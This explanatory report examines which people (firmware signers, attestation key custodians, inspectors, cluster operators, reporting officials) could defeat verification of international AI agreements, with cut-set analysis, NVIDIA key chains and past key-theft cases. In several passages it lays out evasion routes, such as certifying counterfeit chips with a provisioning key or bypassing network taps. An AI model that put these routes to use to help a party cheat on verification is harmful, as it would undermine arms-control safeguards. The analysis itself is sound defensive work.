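# People as single points of failure in AI verification: key custodians, inspectors and vendor staff

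## What does AI verification ask people to do?

AI verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement on artificial intelligence are keeping it. The party being checked, usually a state or a company on its territory, is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. In a treaty between two rivals, each side is both. Most proposals concentrate on AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large models, because people can count them, lock them up and attach instruments to them. Much of the equipment would run automatically, but people would still have to design it, sign its software, look after its keys and repair it. Any of these people may be a single point of failure, an element whose failure defeats the whole system. Safeguards that look separate but depend on the same person are open to common-cause failure, in which one cause makes them all fail together.

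Rival states want such checks because a government that limits its own AI development while its competitor secretly carries on may lose ground and gain little safety, since the competitor's systems still pose the danger. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Their historical example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which new methods of verifying missiles helped to make possible. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the same risk of cheating and assume that the cheat is a well-resourced state. Such a state has means that an ordinary criminal lacks to bribe or threaten the people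 verification relies on, or to plant an employee among them.

As of late November 2026, no international regime for verifying limits on AI was in operation. The closest diplomatic step was talks between the US and China, which had not given either side inspectors in the other's data centres. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would hold a first round by November. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue would cover practices for testing advanced models and a direct line for warning of serious incidents. Experts who spoke to the US broadcaster VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected incident notification at most, and no comprehensive governance of AI. Later in November,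 according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent described an understanding between the two presidents that humans must take part in military decisions, but no written statement contained it.

Evidence about how people behave in verification roles therefore comes mostly from other fields, such as nuclear inspection and cryptographic key management. Trade controls may provide a more direct test. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using checks on exported chips to try out methods that a later AI agreement would need.

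### The six layers

The most detailed scheme is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, a US research organisation, that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared. The paper considers AI work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. A verifier has to check four claims: that the prover really ran the computations it declared, that those computations obeyed the rules, that the known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no hidden data centres exist. The paper identifies six verification layers, each a set of similar methods that covers all four claims, so a complete layer could show compliance on its own.

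| Layer | Evidence it would give | What people would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | Design the features and sign the chips' software | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers the verifier may not trust |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that pass between chips | Vet, install and maintain the taps | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
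| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical readings | Install the sensors and rerun samples of declared work on trusted computers | Imprecise readings; unsolved problems of analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Deliberate disclosures by staff | Report violations to the verifier | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews | Slips and inconsistencies in what staff say | Question staff, or answer questions, within agreed limits | Accomplices may lie undetected |
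| National intelligence | Evidence gathered with or without the prover's help | Recruit sources and intercept communications | Hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues call these layers "largely independent". The claim is about methods. A power meter and a whistleblower, for example, can each reveal a hidden training run without the other. The claim leaves open whether several layers depend on the same people. The paper also qualifies the independence in one place. Chips that block forbidden work could in principle deal with hidden data centres, but only after somebody has tracked down the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters, and that search would probably rely on non-technical methods and satellite images.

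The three technical layers are also far from ready. Baker and colleagues expect that provers could circumvent them until research and infrastructure have made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues consider rules for data-centre computation unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed still need years of research, though they add that physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

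Early verification therefore depends heavily on people. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and five include whistleblower protections, while only four include verification mechanisms on the chip and four include mechanisms outside it. The RAND scheme has no separate layer for inspectors, but several of its methods need them.

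The personnel-based layers rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group silent. To gauge the group's size roughly, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three prominent models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as the staff who build and maintain data centres. But a violator would try to limit the secret to a few people under surveillance, and automation may shrink the workforce that could leak. The headcount of an ordinary project is therefore closer to an upper limit on the number of potential witnesses than to an estimate of it.

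### One chip, from design to repair

The technical layers involve people in a less obvious way. Verifying an AI chip, for example, depends on digital signatures. To sign a file, someone uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a short code from the file. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that this private key signed the file and that not a single character has changed since. But a valid signature does not show who used the key or whether that person was entitled to sign.

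**Design.** Engineers at the chip vendor decide which security features the chip will have. The most important for verification is secure boot. When the chip starts, a small program checks the signature on the firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, and runs it only if the signature is valid. This program usually sits in memory that nobody can rewrite, so a mistake in it lasts for the life of the chip. A lone engineer would find it hard to make an unauthorized change at the factory. One interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that altering an existing chip design normally leaves a paper trail and requires several layers of approval. But the interviewee was describing ordinary commercial practice, and a company that conceals a change on its government's orders could have the approvers' cooperation.

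**Key provisioning.** At the factory, a provisioning engineer runs the equipment that gives the chip its identity. In a common arrangement, the chip receives or generates its own private key, and the vendor signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Another key certifies the one that signed the certificate, and so on up to the root key, a private key on which trust in all the keys below it depends. Vendors normally keep the root key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores private keys and uses them without releasing them. (Baker and colleagues also use the term for a region of a chip reserved for security functions.) The people who hold a key, a share of one, or a credential needed to use one are its custodians. An HSM stops a custodian from taking the key, but it will still sign anything an authorised custodian submits.

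**Installation.** Technicians who work for the data centre, and so usually for the prover, put the chip into a server and connect it. If the regime uses taps or sensors, somebody has to attach those too. Baker and colleagues estimate that one per chip would mean millions of devices. A sensor for each rack of servers would be enough if the parties accept larger margins of error. Inspectors then count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could do this immediately, provided the prover lets them in.

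Once the chip is running, the verifier can request an attestation from it, a signed statement about its identity and the software it runs. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that the signing key is stored in the hardware, where nobody is supposed to be able to extract it, and that the statement ties a measurement of the software to that particular device. The verifier compares this measurement with a reference value for approved software. If an attacker extracts the key, another machine can pose as the chip. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a chip that appears to be in one place while it works in another.

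Someone must also supply the reference value. The vendor's release engineers are the natural source, but a verifier who distrusts the vendor cannot rely on their word alone. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier might produce the value together by simulating a compliant start-up on a system that keeps each side's secrets from the other. Even then, the firmware takes part in measuring itself, so a malicious version might hide its presence. Laboratory staff may therefore have to open some chips and read the memory directly.

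**Update.** Firmware needs corrections, and someone must have the authority to approve each one. A firmware engineer writes the new version, colleagues test it, and a signer at the vendor authorises the HSM to sign it. This last step, firmware signing, makes the chip accept the software. Data-centre staff then load the update. According to Baker and colleagues, the hardware vendor typically grants approval, though it may be feasible to revoke the vendor's key and transfer the authority to a verifier. An agreement could also require several parties to approve each update. Whoever holds the authority can change what the chip does after it has passed every earlier check, so inspectors can infer little about updated firmware from their findings on the previous version.

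**Inspection.** Inspectors return, sometimes without notice, to look for broken seals, missing chips and signs of tampering. They may send a random sample to a laboratory, where analysts strip each chip layer by layer and scan every layer with an electron microscope to check it against the declared design. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. The prover also worries that an inspector may steal information or sabotage equipment. In nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany inspectors throughout a visit, and Baker and colleagues expect the same for AI.

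**Repair.** When a chip breaks down, a data-centre technician or vendor engineer removes it, which may mean opening a tamper-evident enclosure. The replacement has a different key, so a clerk or administrator must replace the old identity in the register with the new one. Someone must also confirm that the removed chip was repaired under supervision or destroyed, not sent to a hidden site. Any of these routine tasks could be used to hide a violation.

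### Disloyalty, incompetence and absence

A person in any of these jobs can fail in three ways. The first is disloyalty, which means knowingly acting against the task that the regime relies on them to do. The other side may have bribed or coerced them, or planted them in the job. Loyalty to the verification task may conflict with loyalty to an employer or a country. By this definition, an engineer who hides a violation on government orders is disloyal, while a whistleblower who exposes it is loyal.

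Incompetence means honest error, which is common in hardware security. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protected computing and hardware trust. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high certification. Some vendors have left exploitable flaws while trying to make secure boot impossible to switch off. If a signer approves a flawed update in good faith, it gets the same valid signature as a sound one.

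Absence means that a person who would do the job properly cannot, for example because a key custodian has died, lost the job or arrived without the key. The harm depends on what the chips do in the meantime. If they keep running, a missing signer delays the next correction and leaves known flaws unfixed. Under offline licensing, a proposal in which chips slow down unless they receive periodic approval, a missing approver could slow a compliant data centre almost to a halt. Baker and colleagues raise the same concern about the chips that issue the licences, which an adversary might sabotage, so they recommend keeping backups in highly secure locations.

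The three failures call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Requiring a second signature makes bribery harder, but work stops if either signer is away. A spare copy of a key lets work continue when the custodian is absent, but it also gives a thief another copy to steal. More staff may catch more errors, but they also give an intelligence service more people to try to recruit.

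A verifier will often not know which failure it has found. An attestation that does not match the reference value could result from a secret modification, a release engineer publishing the wrong value, or an update waiting too long for a signature. For such ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues propose escalating from a request for clarification, through focused investigations and more intrusive checks, to a temporary pause of the computing cluster or partial penalties.

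## Which people do several layers of verification rely on at once?

The six layers gather different kinds of evidence, but several of them rely on some of the same people. An inspector who looks for tampering on chips may also check the seals on power meters, and a vendor that signs firmware for chips could also sign the software of the network taps. The table below covers one violation, an undeclared training run in a data centre the verifier already knows about, and marks the roles whose failure could help the run escape detection at each layer.

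The marks are judgements based on the scheme of Baker and colleagues, on the assumption that the prover is trying to cheat and can give orders to its own technicians. Nobody has tested them in a working regime. For now, everyone who does the same job counts as one unit. The trusted cluster is a small group of computers on which the verifier analyses data from the taps and sensors and reruns samples of the declared work.

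D stands for disloyalty, E for honest error and A for absence. A capital letter means the failure can defeat the layer, and a lowercase letter means the failure only weakens it. Marks in brackets apply only if the agreement gives the role an extra task, such as signing software for the taps.

| Role | Chip features | Network taps | Analog sensors | Whistleblowers | Interviews | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
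| Firmware signer | D e a | (D e a) | (D e a) | – | – | – |
| Attestation root-key custodian | D e a | (d e) | (d e) | – | – | – |
| Chip designers | D E | d a | d | – | – | – |
| Tap and sensor designers | – | D e | D e | – | – | – |
| Installation and repair engineers | d e a | d e a | d e a | – | – | – |
| Inspectors | D e a | D e a | D e a | – | (D e a) | – |
| Trusted-cluster operators | (D e a) | D e a | D e a | – | – | – |
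| Officials who receive reports | (D e a) | (D e a) | (D e a) | D e A | D e a | (D e a) |

### The reasons for the marks

A disloyal firmware signer could approve software that leaves a forbidden run out of the chip's signed records. An honest mistake does less harm, because the prover still has to find and exploit the flaw, and an absent signer only delays corrections. Taps, sensors and the computers that analyse their data may also contain software that somebody must approve. Using one signing service for these devices and the chip would save effort, but it would let one signer affect all three technical layers.

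The custodian of the attestation root key can certify a false chip that responds to the verifier in place of the real one. If the same key is also used to certify taps and sensors, those layers are weaker too, but an inspector can still open an enclosure and examine the device inside.

Chip designers have the only capital E in the table. Baker and colleagues think irreparable design flaws will probably let provers get around the on-chip layer unless there is a major effort to prevent this, which might include replacing millions of chips. The designers also affect the layers outside the chip. A verifier using sensors looks for undeclared work by comparing how much computing the chips could have done with how much the prover declared. If a designer understates the chips' peak performance, the comparison misses some of their capacity. The verifier may also want to rerun samples on chips of the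 same make, which could contain the same backdoor. Partial remedies include having the prover convert its code to run on hardware the verifier trusts.

The strongest taps need the chip designers' cooperation. The fastest links between chips are proprietary, and the memory sits in the same package as the processor, so without the designers' help the taps may capture only the traffic between servers. The RAND paper recommends that the taps and sensors have simple, open designs that all parties use and vet. Vetting makes it harder to plant a hidden function, but any that reviewers miss will be in every device.

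Installation and repair engineers can lay a hidden power cable or route a data cable around a tap. They get small letters because honest inspectors may find the evidence later, whereas nobody checks after the inspectors. The on-chip layer needs random inspections for tampering unless the chips are tamper-proof, which is still a hard technical problem. The enclosures of the taps and sensors need these inspections too. Inspectors may also collect the readings. Baker and colleagues suggest that they examine the sensors' logs on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do with the agency's instruments in nuclear plants.

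The operators of the trusted cluster handle the evidence from both the taps and the sensors, so they can defeat both layers. To protect the prover's secrets, the cluster may release only a yes or a no, which makes a false "compliant" hard to tell from a true one. If the parties also have the chips' own records checked there, the operators can defeat that third technical layer too.

Someone must then receive the findings and act on them. Baker and colleagues call for personnel security and a secure system for tracking findings, but they do not specify which organisations should run the checks. If a single office receives all the findings, its officials can suppress them. If that office is unstaffed, a whistleblower programme stops because employees have nobody to tell, whereas analysts can still examine stored data from a tap later.

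### The smallest groups that could defeat the regime

In reliability engineering, a minimal cut set is a group of parts whose joint failure brings down a system, though the system survives if any one of them keeps working. The idea also applies to people. A violation has to get past every verification layer in use, so a cut set must include, for each layer, someone who can defeat it.

In a regime with only the three technical layers, disloyal inspectors could defeat all three by themselves. If the inspectors are honest, defeating the regime takes one of six pairs of roles. Each pair combines a role that could defeat the chips' own records (the firmware signer, the root-key custodian or the chip designers) with one that could defeat both the taps and the sensors (the designers of those devices or the trusted-cluster operators). The bracketed marks show where one role may be enough. For example,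 a firmware signer who also approves the software of the taps and sensors could defeat all three layers alone.

Adding whistleblower programmes and interviews puts the receiving officials in every cut set. The smallest is now the pair of inspectors and officials, and each of the six other pairs needs the officials as a third member. If national intelligence is also added, no combination of the roles in the table can defeat every layer, because intelligence officers can collect evidence without the prover's help and report it to their own government. But if an agreement gave one office the findings of all six layers and sole power to decide which to pass on, that office would be a single point of failure, however good the instruments were.

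These counts are of roles, and the number of people who have to fail varies by role. A firmware release, unlike a change to a chip design, may need only one person's approval if the vendor has no further safeguard, and one operator on a night shift may be enough to falsify a result. Two roles could therefore fail because only two people did.

A single decision could also compromise several layers, because people who look separate in the table may have the same employer, government or supervisor. Baker and colleagues consider the case in which a government coordinates its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users against the verifier. The firmware signer, the root-key custodian and the chip designers may also all work for one vendor. If that vendor builds and services the trusted cluster too, its management can supply both halves of several of the pairs.

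The same problem arises on the verifier's side. Inspectors, cluster operators and receiving officials would often belong to one agency, which would then contain the smallest cut set for the five layers other than intelligence. An agency set up to find violations has little reason to order its staff to miss them, but the prover might recruit a senior supervisor, or a government might decide that a diplomatic success matters more than an awkward finding. Baker and colleagues mention a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews, but those interviewers would still share one employer.

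### How much one shared person costs

Suppose that each of three layers misses a violation 10% of the time and that their misses are independent. All three then miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Now suppose that one person can defeat all three layers and that the prover has compromised this person with probability 1%. In that 1% of cases the violation always passes. In the other 99% it passes only if all three layers happen to miss it:

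0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099

The result is about 1.1%, eleven times the earlier figure. The inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows the miss rates of layers that do not yet exist or how often a rival state would succeed in recruiting the right person.

In general, if the person is compromised with probability p and each of n independent layers misses with probability m, the violation passes with probability p + (1 − p)mⁿ. This cannot fall below p, however many layers there are. With the figures above, a fourth layer that the same person can defeat lowers the total only from 1.10% to 1.01%, while one beyond that person's reach lowers it to 0.11%. With only the original three layers, halving each layer's miss rate lowers the total to 1.01%, and halving the probability of compromise lowers it to 0.6%. Once the probability of compromise reaches about 0.1%, it adds as much risk as the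 chance that all three layers miss.

By the same formula, a common superior can cancel the benefit of requiring two people. If defeating the regime takes two people, each compromised independently with probability 1%, both are compromised once in 10,000 cases, and the total is 0.11%. If one manager can direct both and the prover recruits that manager with probability 1%, the total is 1.1% again.

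Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator picks the route on which it is least likely to be caught, so a verification regime is about as strong as its coverage of that route. An intelligence service can apply the same reasoning to staff and concentrate on the person who could compromise the most layers of verification. The average rate of disloyalty among ordinary employees would then understate the risk.

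### A design with fewer signers and more guards

The on-chip layer relies on signatures, so whoever can sign firmware or certify device keys may affect every chip of a given model. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes to avoid most of this reliance, and describes equipment that the parties could add to existing data centres. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya argues that two rival states cannot realistically produce a complex chip that both trust. Arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear verification, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

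The system separates collecting evidence from judging it. Network taps on the links into and out of a group of servers compute hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if the data change. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover keeps the data or a means of reproducing them. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre. These computers form at least three small clusters with different suppliers, hardware and software. The prover, the verifier and a third party each trust one of the clusters. Each cluster reruns the work and checks it against the rules. The isolated computers send out a verdict only if all the clusters agree, and a disagreement leads to an investigation.

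This changes several rows of the table. The taps would use fixed circuits without software, so no one would need to sign firmware updates for them. They would still sign their hashes, but Cankaya does not want signing keys or tamper-evident seals to be the only defence against a counterfeit device. The prover also recomputes the hashes to check that the verifier's tap sends nothing else. Signatures keep one important use. The evaluation computers could require signatures from both the prover and the verifier before running a program, so a disloyal signer on one side could not introduce a program alone.

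A disloyal operator of one evaluation cluster could no longer produce a false "compliant", because the other two would disagree, but could still block every verdict. The protection also depends on the clusters having little in common. Cankaya warns against shared components and code, but doesn't specify which screening programs the clusters would run. If all three ran a program from the same team, that team could make them all miss violations by hiding one flaw in it.

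In return, the design needs more people on site. Someone has to continuously monitor who enters the data centre, what devices they touch, how the taps are cabled and what happens around the perimeter. Inspectors examine random samples of the optical parts, seals and sensors. Cankaya treats guarding, access control and inspection as prerequisites, and warns that the verifier could steal secrets through compromised guards and inspectors. The proposed answer is mixed teams whose members watch one another.

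Guards and inspectors are in some ways safer to depend on than signers. A corrupt signer could affect thousands of data centres with one signature, while a corrupt guard team affects only one building. The prover would also have to keep the deception going for months, through every change of shift. Even so, one large building may hold enough chips for a serious violation, and the difference shrinks if the same agency supplies the guards for every site.

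Random sampling cannot replace these people. Cankaya calculates that if 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the recorded work breaks the rules, provided that every check would expose a violation. But if a technician has routed a cable around the tap, the hidden traffic never enters the records, so more sampling will not find it. The draft is weakest here. It leaves secure installation out of its scope, includes a question to readers about how to install and power the taps, and describes its threat analysis as under-developed.

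### Employees as independent witnesses

Whistleblower programmes and interviews can help because they rely on people outside the chain of signers, inspectors and operators. A corrupt signer may need no accomplice at the vendor, but many people have to take part in the training run that the signature conceals. Baker and colleagues list the likely witnesses to undeclared work in a known data centre: the researchers and engineers who carry it out, those whose permitted work serves as cover, the officials who order it, the specialists who spoof the instruments and the staff who manage the cluster.

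Some of these specialists are rare. One academic told Baker and colleagues that perhaps a handful of groups in the United States do very good research on attacking hardware, and that the country has 100 to 200 hardware-security researchers, including students. Another estimated that Europe has 200 or more serious researchers. A verifier might be able to identify most of them and offer each a confidential way to report. A state could respond by secretly training its own specialists, but the trainers would also be potential witnesses.

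Employees need a safe way to report even when their employer may be watching. Ordinary encrypted messages offer little protection to someone who works under cameras or on a computer that the employer has tampered with. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the prover regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office secured by the verifier, where they could check the prover's declarations about their own work. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that the length of a visit wouldn't reveal who had reported something. The prover might leave out the people who know most, or send impostors. To detect this, the verifier could compare the list of employees sent with publications and social media, and any impostor could also expose the deception.

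Such programmes add more when a violation has more accomplices and when those accomplices are less loyal. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each accomplice has a 2% chance of reporting and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, for ten accomplices and 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, for three hundred. If the technical layers and their shared signer let a violation pass 1.1% of the time, the chance that it passes and also goes unreported is about 0.9% with ten accomplices and less than 0.003% with three hundred.

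A violator will therefore try to stay near the lower number. The employees' decisions about whether to speak up are also unlikely to be independent. Accomplices chosen for their loyalty, working under the same surveillance and afraid of the same punishment, may all keep quiet. Those who say nothing to a whistleblower office will probably also lie in interviews, and an intelligence service will find them hard to recruit. Whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence therefore rely on largely the same people. Intercepted communications are a more independent source because they do not require any accomplice to cooperate.

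Rewards may make reporting more likely. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the fines their tips lead to, and reported awards of about $600 million for 2023. But a reward does not help if the person who receives the report does not pass it on. If there is a 1% chance that the prover has compromised the only reporting office, the probability that no report from three hundred potential witnesses gets through rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. A second office with different staff and a different employer would remove most of that increase.

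## What can someone who holds a firmware or attestation key do?

How much damage a key custodian can do depends on the key. The table compares the four kinds that matter most for verification, using NVIDIA's data-centre hardware as the model where public documents describe it. Licence-signing keys for AI chips are still only a proposal.

| Key | Who holds it | What misuse allows | Devices affected | Can anyone revoke it? |
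|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key | The chip vendor | Altered firmware that the chip accepts as genuine | Every chip that accepts the key | Only if the chip has a way to stop accepting it |
| Attestation root and the keys below it | The vendor's headquarters and factories | A false device with a valid certificate | One factory's output, or a whole product line | Yes for the lower keys, but genuine chips lose their certificates too; a new root needs a change at every verifier |
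| Per-device key | The chip itself | Another machine can pose as that chip | One chip | Yes, but the chip then loses its identity for good |
| Licence-signing key | The manufacturer or a regulator, under the proposals | Forbidden chips keep running, or permitted ones stop | Every chip that needs the licence | Licences expire by themselves; a new key probably needs a firmware update |

### Firmware and licence keys

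*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the H100, a data-centre chip, starts up. NVIDIA keeps the chip's security design largely secret, so the researchers pieced the process together from patents, talks, forum posts and their own experiments. The chip contains several small processors that start one after another. Unchangeable code checks the first processor's firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip checks it too. Each processor then checks the next one's firmware. The researchers could not observe the last step, but they expect it to need NVIDIA's signature, as the others do.

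The prover's technicians already have the access they need to load altered firmware and lack only a signature. With one, they could install a version that understates how much the chip has computed or gives the operator access to secrets in the chip's memory.

Attestation is a second obstacle, because measurement on the H100 begins in code that nobody can rewrite. The attacker would also need either a false reference value or firmware that can misreport the code that starts after it. The same company signs the firmware and publishes the reference values, although these are separate tasks.

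The chip vendor is not the only firmware signer. In *Part II* of a study of hardware that could enforce AI agreements, Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out that several manufacturers make the components on a single AI accelerator, and that many of these components run their own firmware. A verifier that has vetted NVIDIA's signers may still depend on the signers at a company that makes network controllers.

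Holders of licence-signing keys would issue the periodic approvals that offline licensing needs. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, proposes a security module that would block a data-centre AI chip unless it had both current firmware and a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. A disloyal licence signer could keep a forbidden cluster running or shut down a permitted one. One wrongful thirty-day licence would let a forbidden cluster run for at most thirty days, but someone who stole the key could go on issuing licences until the chips stopped accepting licences signed with it.

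The firmware signer would remain more powerful than the licence signer. Petrie and Aarne suggest that modified firmware could add a licence requirement to existing chips. A later firmware version could remove it, and no licence signer could prevent that. The CNAS proposal would also force users to install updates that fix known flaws. This would fix the flaws quickly, but if a disloyal signer approved a bad version, it would also reach owners who would otherwise have waited to update.

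### The keys behind an attestation

NVIDIA burns an identity key into each H100 during manufacture. When the chip starts, it derives a separate attestation key and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for it. According to Gu and colleagues, the chain has five certificates: one for the attestation key, one for the device, one for the NVIDIA provisioning authority that certified the device, one for the model and one for the root. A verifier gets the first two from the chip and the other three from NVIDIA's driver software. It then replaces the root certificate with its own stored copy, because a tampered driver could have supplied a false one.

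The verifier checks the signatures and uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. If none has been revoked, the verifier requests the attestation, which contains 64 measurement records, and compares the records with reference values from another NVIDIA service. These reference values have their own signature chain. For the company's networking products, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a three-level chain used only to sign reference values.

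An NVIDIA document last updated in March 2026 lists where the company keeps each identity key for its switch trays, the units that connect chips within a rack. The root key is in a central company service, and the next key is in a system at NVIDIA's headquarters. Each manufacturing facility has provisioning keys, which certify the devices made there. The last key is in a security chip in the tray and signs the attestations. The document lists systems and sites, but not how many people can operate them.

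A person who can use a factory's provisioning key can create a new key pair on an ordinary computer and certify it as a genuine device, without touching any firmware. Customers must be able to download the reference values, so the false device can copy the correct ones into its attestation. Every signature will be valid and every measurement will match. The prover could enter such devices in the register in place of real chips and move the real ones to a hidden site. Inspectors who count chips might notice, but the attestations would not reveal it.

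The root key's custodian could commit the same fraud for every factory and model below it, and could also create a provisioning authority that no factory has ever used. For some products, the verifier has no alternative to this root. NVIDIA states that all its external security chips carry certificates under an NVIDIA root and that it does not support attestation certificates from anyone else.

Someone who holds the key that signs reference values could also list altered firmware as approved, and someone who holds the key that signs revocation answers could report a revoked chip as good. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* includes a sample of the revocation service's own certificate, which was valid for three years from October 2023. The certificate has a standard field that lets clients skip checking whether it has been revoked. A client that relied on this field would have accepted answers from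 a thief with the matching key until the certificate expired.

An operator who runs the verification software locally still depends on NVIDIA. Intel explains in its documentation for a rival attestation service that a local verifier gets the reference values and the revocation status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA alone therefore determines whether the device is genuine, whether its software is approved and whether its certificates are still valid.

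A per-device key is the least powerful, because its holder can impersonate only one chip. A thief could copy it to many machines, but a verifier with a register of chips would notice the same identity appearing in two places at once. A prover would need about a thousand of these keys to hide a thousand chips by impersonation, but only one provisioning key to certify a thousand false devices. Academic researchers extracted attestation keys by physical attack in 2025, so guarding the custodians does not protect every key.

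### Four lost keys

The extortion group Lapsus$ attacked NVIDIA on 23 February 2022, according to Vumetric's *Nvidia’s Stolen Code-Signing Certs Used to Sign Malware* (2022). The group then leaked about 20GB of data, including two code-signing certificates and the means to sign with them. The certificates were for Windows programs and drivers, not for AI chip firmware. By early March, researchers had found malicious files with NVIDIA signatures. According to Threatpost, these included a tool for stealing stored passwords, several remote-access trojans and a Windows driver.

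Both stolen NVIDIA certificates had already expired, but Windows still accepted them for drivers. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* says one was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018. The immediate cause was theft by outsiders, but the intruders could still reach keys whose certificates had expired years earlier, which also suggests some carelessness.

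Revocation came late. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* reported that in the first days, administrators had to write their own blocking rules while they waited for Microsoft to act. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* later described a leaked NVIDIA certificate as revoked. Windows reports an error when someone tries to load a driver signed with a revoked certificate, but Sophos notes that Microsoft revokes a certificate only after someone notices and reports the malware.

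In 2023, extortionists broke into MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and leaked private keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a PC's firmware before the machine starts. The PC's maker permanently burns a fingerprint of its public key into the hardware so that an attacker cannot substitute another key. MSI could not effectively revoke the leaked keys because it could not replace the fingerprint in machines it had already sold. Here too the thieves were outsiders, though MSI had kept the keys where an intruder could get them.

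PKfail (2024) resulted from carelessness at several companies and did not require a thief. A firmware supplier had given computer makers a sample platform key for testing, with a label warning against using it in products. The platform key is at the top of the system that decides which start-up software a PC will accept. Many manufacturers shipped the sample key anyway, so computers from competing brands depended on one key that none of the manufacturers controlled, and its private half eventually leaked. To replace the key, each manufacturer had to issue an update for each affected model, and each owner had to install it. Machines without updates remained exposed.

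The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the best-documented case. Storm-0558, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government, obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The group used it to forge login tokens, the signed files that show a mail server which user has logged in. From May 2023 it read the mail of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The department's staff detected the intrusion on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day.

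Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced keys for consumer accounts by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand, automated the process, or set up an alert for ageing keys. A separate flaw let a key for consumer accounts open the mailboxes of companies and governments.

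Nobody has established how the key left Microsoft. The company investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider had stolen the key while staff were creating it. In September 2023 Microsoft wrote that the key had most probably leaked through a crash dump, a file saved when a program fails. It later acknowledged that it had found no dump containing the key. Outside attackers certainly used the key, and carelessness kept it usable, but nobody has ruled out that a disloyal employee took it.

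The cases are weak evidence of how often signers are disloyal. Extortionists publish what they steal, and a bad test key is visible in the products that contain it, but an employee who quietly signs one altered file leaves a valid signature and perhaps no victim who complains. The cases are better evidence that large, competent companies lose important keys without help from a disloyal employee.

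### What revocation can repair

Revocation worked best for Microsoft because the company controlled both the key and the servers that checked its signatures. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, and then cleared stored data so that existing forged tokens also stopped working. Almost immediately, the group began phishing and trying other ways back in, which Microsoft took as a sign that the group had lost its access. At MSI, the check took place inside machines that the company could no longer change.

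In an AI verification regime, the verifier would check attestation certificates itself and could reject a revoked one the same day. A stolen firmware key is harder to deal with because the chip checks the signatures, perhaps with a public key that the vendor fixed during manufacture. Unless the designers provided a spare key or a way to disable the old one, the chip will keep accepting firmware from whoever has the stolen key.

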